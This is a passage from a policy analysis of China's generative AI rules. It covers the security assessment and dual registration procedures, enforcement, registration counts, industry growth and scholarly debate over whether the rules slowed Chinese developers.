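The recommendation rules support Huang only in part. Article 15 forbids providers from using algorithms to restrict other internet services unreasonably, disrupt them, or engage in monopolistic or unfair competition. Article 14 bans manipulation of search rankings, but only when a provider does it to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Neither article expressly bans a company from favouring its own products. The rules are therefore a better precedent for a general ban on unfair competition, which the draft already contained, than for the specific requirement Huang had in mind.

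The Interim Measures kept the general ban on unfair competition and extended it to monopolies. If an AI search engine recommended its owner's shop, a regulator would still have to show that this was monopolistic or unfair. The EU's Digital Markets Act is more explicit. It forbids large platforms designated as gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than competitors' similar products. The United States mainly relies on general antitrust law.

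Chinese courts have applied unfair competition law to other disputes about generative AI. The OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes a Beijing ruling against a company that used another firm's model structure and parameters without permission for a feature that turns pictures into comics. In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, the rights holder also claimed unfair competition, but the trial court rejected that claim, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Both disputes concern copying, so they don't test Huang's example.

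### Narrow rules or one broad law

Sheehan, not Huang, compared China's approach to regulating AI with the EU's. In the DigiChina forum, he called China's rules "vertical" because each set covers a particular application or group of applications. He called the EU's AI Act "horizontal" because it covers most uses of the technology. In his July 2023 paper, he added that no regulation is entirely vertical or horizontal.

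Sheehan sees precision as the strength of narrow rules, because regulators can write a specific remedy for a specific problem. However, they need new rules whenever the technology or their concerns change, and companies may struggle to keep track of overlapping requirements. But regulators also gain experience and can reuse their tools, which helped the CAC draft the generative AI rules quickly. A broad law avoids some of these repeated additions but can take a long time to write. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the AI Act, but the EU was moving so slowly that China went first.

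The contrast matters less for copyright than it appears to. The EU permits text mining under the 2019 directive, not the AI Act, and China's Interim Measures also depend on separate copyright law. A broad Chinese AI law would help the company with the novels only if it included an exception for training or prompted lawmakers to write one.

After the State Council announced plans for an AI law in June 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law. Sun and Zeng saw the model law as a likely precursor to a comprehensive statute. They noted that, unlike the Interim Measures, it did not appear to be limited to services for the public. As of September 2026, China had not enacted a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

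Chinese regulators have continued to write narrow rules. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) lists measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, and on chatbots that imitate human personality, in force since 15 July 2026.

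## Security assessments, algorithm filing and the effect on Chinese developers

Huang's claim that a security assessment before release would mean extra due diligence was safe, because any compulsory check creates work. In the DigiChina forum, he did not estimate how much work, describe the compliance help that QiAnXin had explored selling, or name a customer for it. Specialist help did become part of the process. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who guide AI companies through approval. The lawyers described a more demanding procedure than the draft spelled out.

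### From Article 6 to Article 17

Article 6 of the draft, as translated by Huang and colleagues, required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC under existing rules and register their algorithms with the CAC before offering generative AI to the public.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures keeps the security assessment and algorithm filing duties but limits them to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (AGORA copy), meaning services that could sway what people think or bring them together to act. The assessment rules cited in the draft already had this limit in their title, so the draft had extended them to every public service, and the final text reversed that. Sun and Zeng describe the change as a targeted approach that avoids a blanket requirement. The final text also drops the words "before using" and refers providers to the recommendation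 rules, which allow ten working days after launch to file an algorithm.

In practice, the narrower wording seems to have spared few companies. Ciel Qi, an emerging technology researcher, warned in ChinaTalk in 2023 that the government could interpret the phrase broadly enough to include any provider serving the public. Bit Wise's sources later confirmed most of this, saying that regulators applied the phrase to all typical public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

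### How a service gets approved

The CAC also built a procedure that appears in neither text. Chinese lawyers call the result a "dual registration system". Algorithm filing continues, largely as a formality. Public services then go through generative AI registration, in which officials test the model itself. An app that only calls someone else's registered model goes through a lighter app registration. The times in this table come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, so they are only a rough guide.

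| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI registration | App registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Providers whose algorithms could sway opinion or mobilise people | Providers of public services that run on their own or a heavily retrained model | Providers of public apps that call a registered model directly |
| What they submit | Details of the service and algorithm, and a self-assessment | Assessment report, user agreement, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions | Simplified papers that rely on the model's existing registration |
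| Who reviews it | Provincial and national CAC | Provincial and national CAC | Provincial CAC |
| Reported time | 2 to 5 months or more | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |

To register a generative AI model, the company does its own security assessment using the TC260 standard. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial office can try the model before the public does. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected these tests to focus on content.

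The lawyers' accounts conflict on much of the rest. Some said companies start the procedure, while others said the CAC asks for it after the algorithm filing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, others said these offices only pass the papers to Beijing, and a few had heard that the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing. Practice may simply differ between provinces.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, as reporting that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which made registration work like a licence. The repeated testing supports Sheehan's view. Zhang's own *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also supports it, calling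 the assessment before launch a licensing requirement. A company cannot formally fail, because it can always change the model and try again, but the process may take a long time. The CAC publishes only the successes, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC could not keep up with applications and was considering full checks only for riskier models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the procedure and reduce companies' costs.

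### One company, three products

The Interim Measures exempt a coding assistant that a software company builds for its own engineers, as long as the public cannot use it. 朱 and 吕 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, explain in their guide *企业AI备案了吗？* that closed internal tools normally need neither generative AI registration nor app registration. The company still has to control what its staff paste into the assistant, because other laws protect customer records and trade secrets.

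If the company then trains a model and launches a public chatbot, the chatbot needs the security assessment, the algorithm filing and the full generative AI registration, which includes tests by officials. The company would also need the full registration if it downloaded an unregistered open model, ran it on its own servers and offered it to the public under its own name.

Its last product is a homework app that sends pupils' questions to another developer's registered model. Many companies assume that the developer's registration covers them, according to 朱 and 吕, but the app needs its own registration with the local CAC office and must display the model's name and registration number. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau also says that app providers must complete their own registration and assessment, and that registration is an entry procedure and does not prove safety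 (Yicai, 2026).

The homework app could still have to go through the longer procedure. Writing prompts for the model or connecting it to a library of textbooks does not normally change the app's status, but substantial retraining can. 朱 and 吕 note that the published rules set no threshold for how much retraining is substantial. They suggest considering whether the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) have changed, whether it has gained materially different abilities, and who controls it. A start-up that retrains a model to explain algebra better therefore cannot be sure which procedure applies.

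### Penalties and enforcement

Article 20 of the draft included fines, which the CAC later dropped, and required regulators to suspend or terminate a provider's service if the provider refused to correct a violation or the case was serious. Article 21 of the Interim Measures allows suspension but not termination. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue warnings, criticise a company publicly and order corrections, then suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Breaches of the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws still carry the penalties in those laws.

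The fine was probably never the main deterrent, because its maximum of 100,000 yuan (about US$14,500 at early 2026 exchange rates) would hurt a large developer less than a few months without a product to sell. Enforcement has since become more active. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI applications, with missing registrations among its first targets. 朱 and 吕 report that authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase, though this total includes other kinds of violation.

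Neither the EU nor the United States requires every public chatbot to pass a comparable government test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and notify the European Commission, but they do not need its approval for each release. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the Act provides for a conformity assessment before sale, which companies can often carry out themselves. No American federal statute requires a licence to launch a chatbot, although the government can delay a release in other ways, including through export controls. China's test also differs because political content is central to it.

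### Productive potential

Huang ended by doubting whether Chinese tools could match the "productive potential, profitability, and consumer excitement" of other markets. The registration totals below show how many products reached the public despite the checks. They come from Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Cyberspace Administration registration of generative AI services*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 朱 and 吕, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

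| Date | Services with generative AI registration | Apps with app registration |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies registered more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. App registrations rose from an average of about 24 a month through April to about 71 a month afterwards, and the rate for services roughly doubled. The CAC's campaign began in April, so some of the increase may come from companies registering products they were already running.

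The counts are also a poor guide to quality. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the generative AI registrations with algorithm filings under the deep synthesis rules and found 3,739 tools in April 2025. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 of them. DeepSeek had only three, although it had surprised foreign observers that year with a model that matched leading Western ones. The names of 971 tools included the words "large model", but Trivium suspects that most were lightly adapted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

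DeepSeek's success partly answers Huang's doubt by showing that a company could develop a competitive model under the Interim Measures. It is weaker evidence about productivity, which depends on how businesses use the models. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that the city's main AI companies have served more than 30,000 institutions and handle 746 million model calls a day. It also reports 1.439 billion registered users, more than China's population, so the figure must count accounts rather than people. These figures don't measure whether the models made anyone's work faster or better.

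### Profitability

Huang's doubt about profit is harder to dismiss. The clearest figure from a listed developer in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024) is Baidu's. The company attributed 656 million yuan of its cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2023 to generative AI and foundation models, about 8% of the 8.4 billion total. That figure is revenue before the costs of chips, staff and electricity.

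Newer figures show that the industry is growing, but not whether it is profitable. ECNS's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026) reports an official estimate that the core AI industry would exceed 1.2 trillion yuan, with more than 6,000 companies. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. The number of entrants suggests that founders expect to make money, but it also increases competition. Triolo and Schaefer found that Baidu's rivals were already offering discounts to win business customers in 2024, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has complained that China has far too many models and too few applications.

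### Consumer excitement

The evidence clearly contradicts pessimism about consumer interest. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year, according to official figures in Cao (2026), *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*. The share of the population using it rose from 17.6% to 42.8%. An official report covered by China Daily (2025) found that people under 40 made up about three quarters of users. Answering questions was the most common use, ahead of office work and creating images or videos.

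Chinese companies faced limited foreign competition for these users. OpenAI does not accept registrations from China, and Sun and Zeng describe people buying ChatGPT accounts on the shopping site Taobao instead. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Apple removed more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese store in 2023, shortly before the rules took effect. So although the regulations burdened Chinese developers, they also protected them from some of their strongest competitors.

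### Did the rules slow developers down?

Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, argue that the rules were meant to slow development. (Huang here is Yue Huang, a law professor in Guangzhou.) They write that Chinese officials used to tolerate internet companies that tested legal limits, but shifted to prevention once the political stakes rose. On this reading, the party leadership feared that chatbots could weaken its control of information and accepted slower development to protect that control. Abiri and Huang welcome the slowdown because they think it could ease an international race to release AI with too few safeguards.

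Their argument explains why political content dominates the checks, but it explains less well why the CAC removed so many of the draft's harshest requirements within three months. The industry's fast growth since 2023 counts against their prediction that the rules would slow development. It does not disprove their claim about motives, since regulators can try to slow an industry and fail.

Qi considered the rules' effects rather than motives. She expected content controls to narrow training data and weaken models, compliance to absorb the resources of small companies, and fear of generating something illegal to put users off. The prediction about users looks wrong, because their number has grown. DeepSeek shows that weaker models were not inevitable. Her point about small companies is more persuasive, because a fixed set of documents and tests takes up a larger share of a start-up's time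 than of Alibaba's. The number of new companies does not show whether she was right, because nobody counts the founders whom the procedure deterred. Qi also wrote that a slowdown was not inevitable and that regulators might soften the rules.

Zhang reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the Interim Measures give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and local officials that Beijing wants AI to grow. The government invests in the industry, supplies it and buys from it, and a weak economy in 2023 gave it another reason to be lenient. Zhang thought this leniency could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones, at the risk of accidents later. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* also describes the revision as biased towards innovation. For example, the revision dropped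 a three-month retraining deadline that would have forced developers to adjust models outside their normal schedule.

Zhang's account fits the revision and the growth that followed better than the other two accounts. But demand for chatbots rose around the world, so growth in China does not prove that the signal worked. "Lenient" also does not fit the system well, because officials may test a model repeatedly before the public can use it. The rules seem to have been lenient about accuracy and penalties but strict about political content.

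Seaton Huang's doubt was about draft rules that never took effect, so the outcome does not simply refute it. Nobody can observe how Baidu or DeepSeek would have coped with a duty to guarantee true answers. The check before release is a fairer test of his concern, because it survived and became more demanding in practice. Hundreds of services passed it, and hundreds of millions of people used generative AI. At least where consumer interest is concerned, the industry could handle the extra due diligence.

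American chip controls make the effect of China's rules harder to judge. If a Chinese model falls behind an American one, a shortage of chips may explain the gap as well as censorship does. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, six months before Huang wrote, and tightened the controls a year later. In December 2023 its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that one aim was to slow Chinese companies training the most advanced models. Triolo and Schaefer named regulation and computing power as the two main obstacles to profit. By mid-2024 they thought regulation had settled down for the moment but hardware would become a growing problem. Huang's commentary mentions legal and financial hurdles but not chips.
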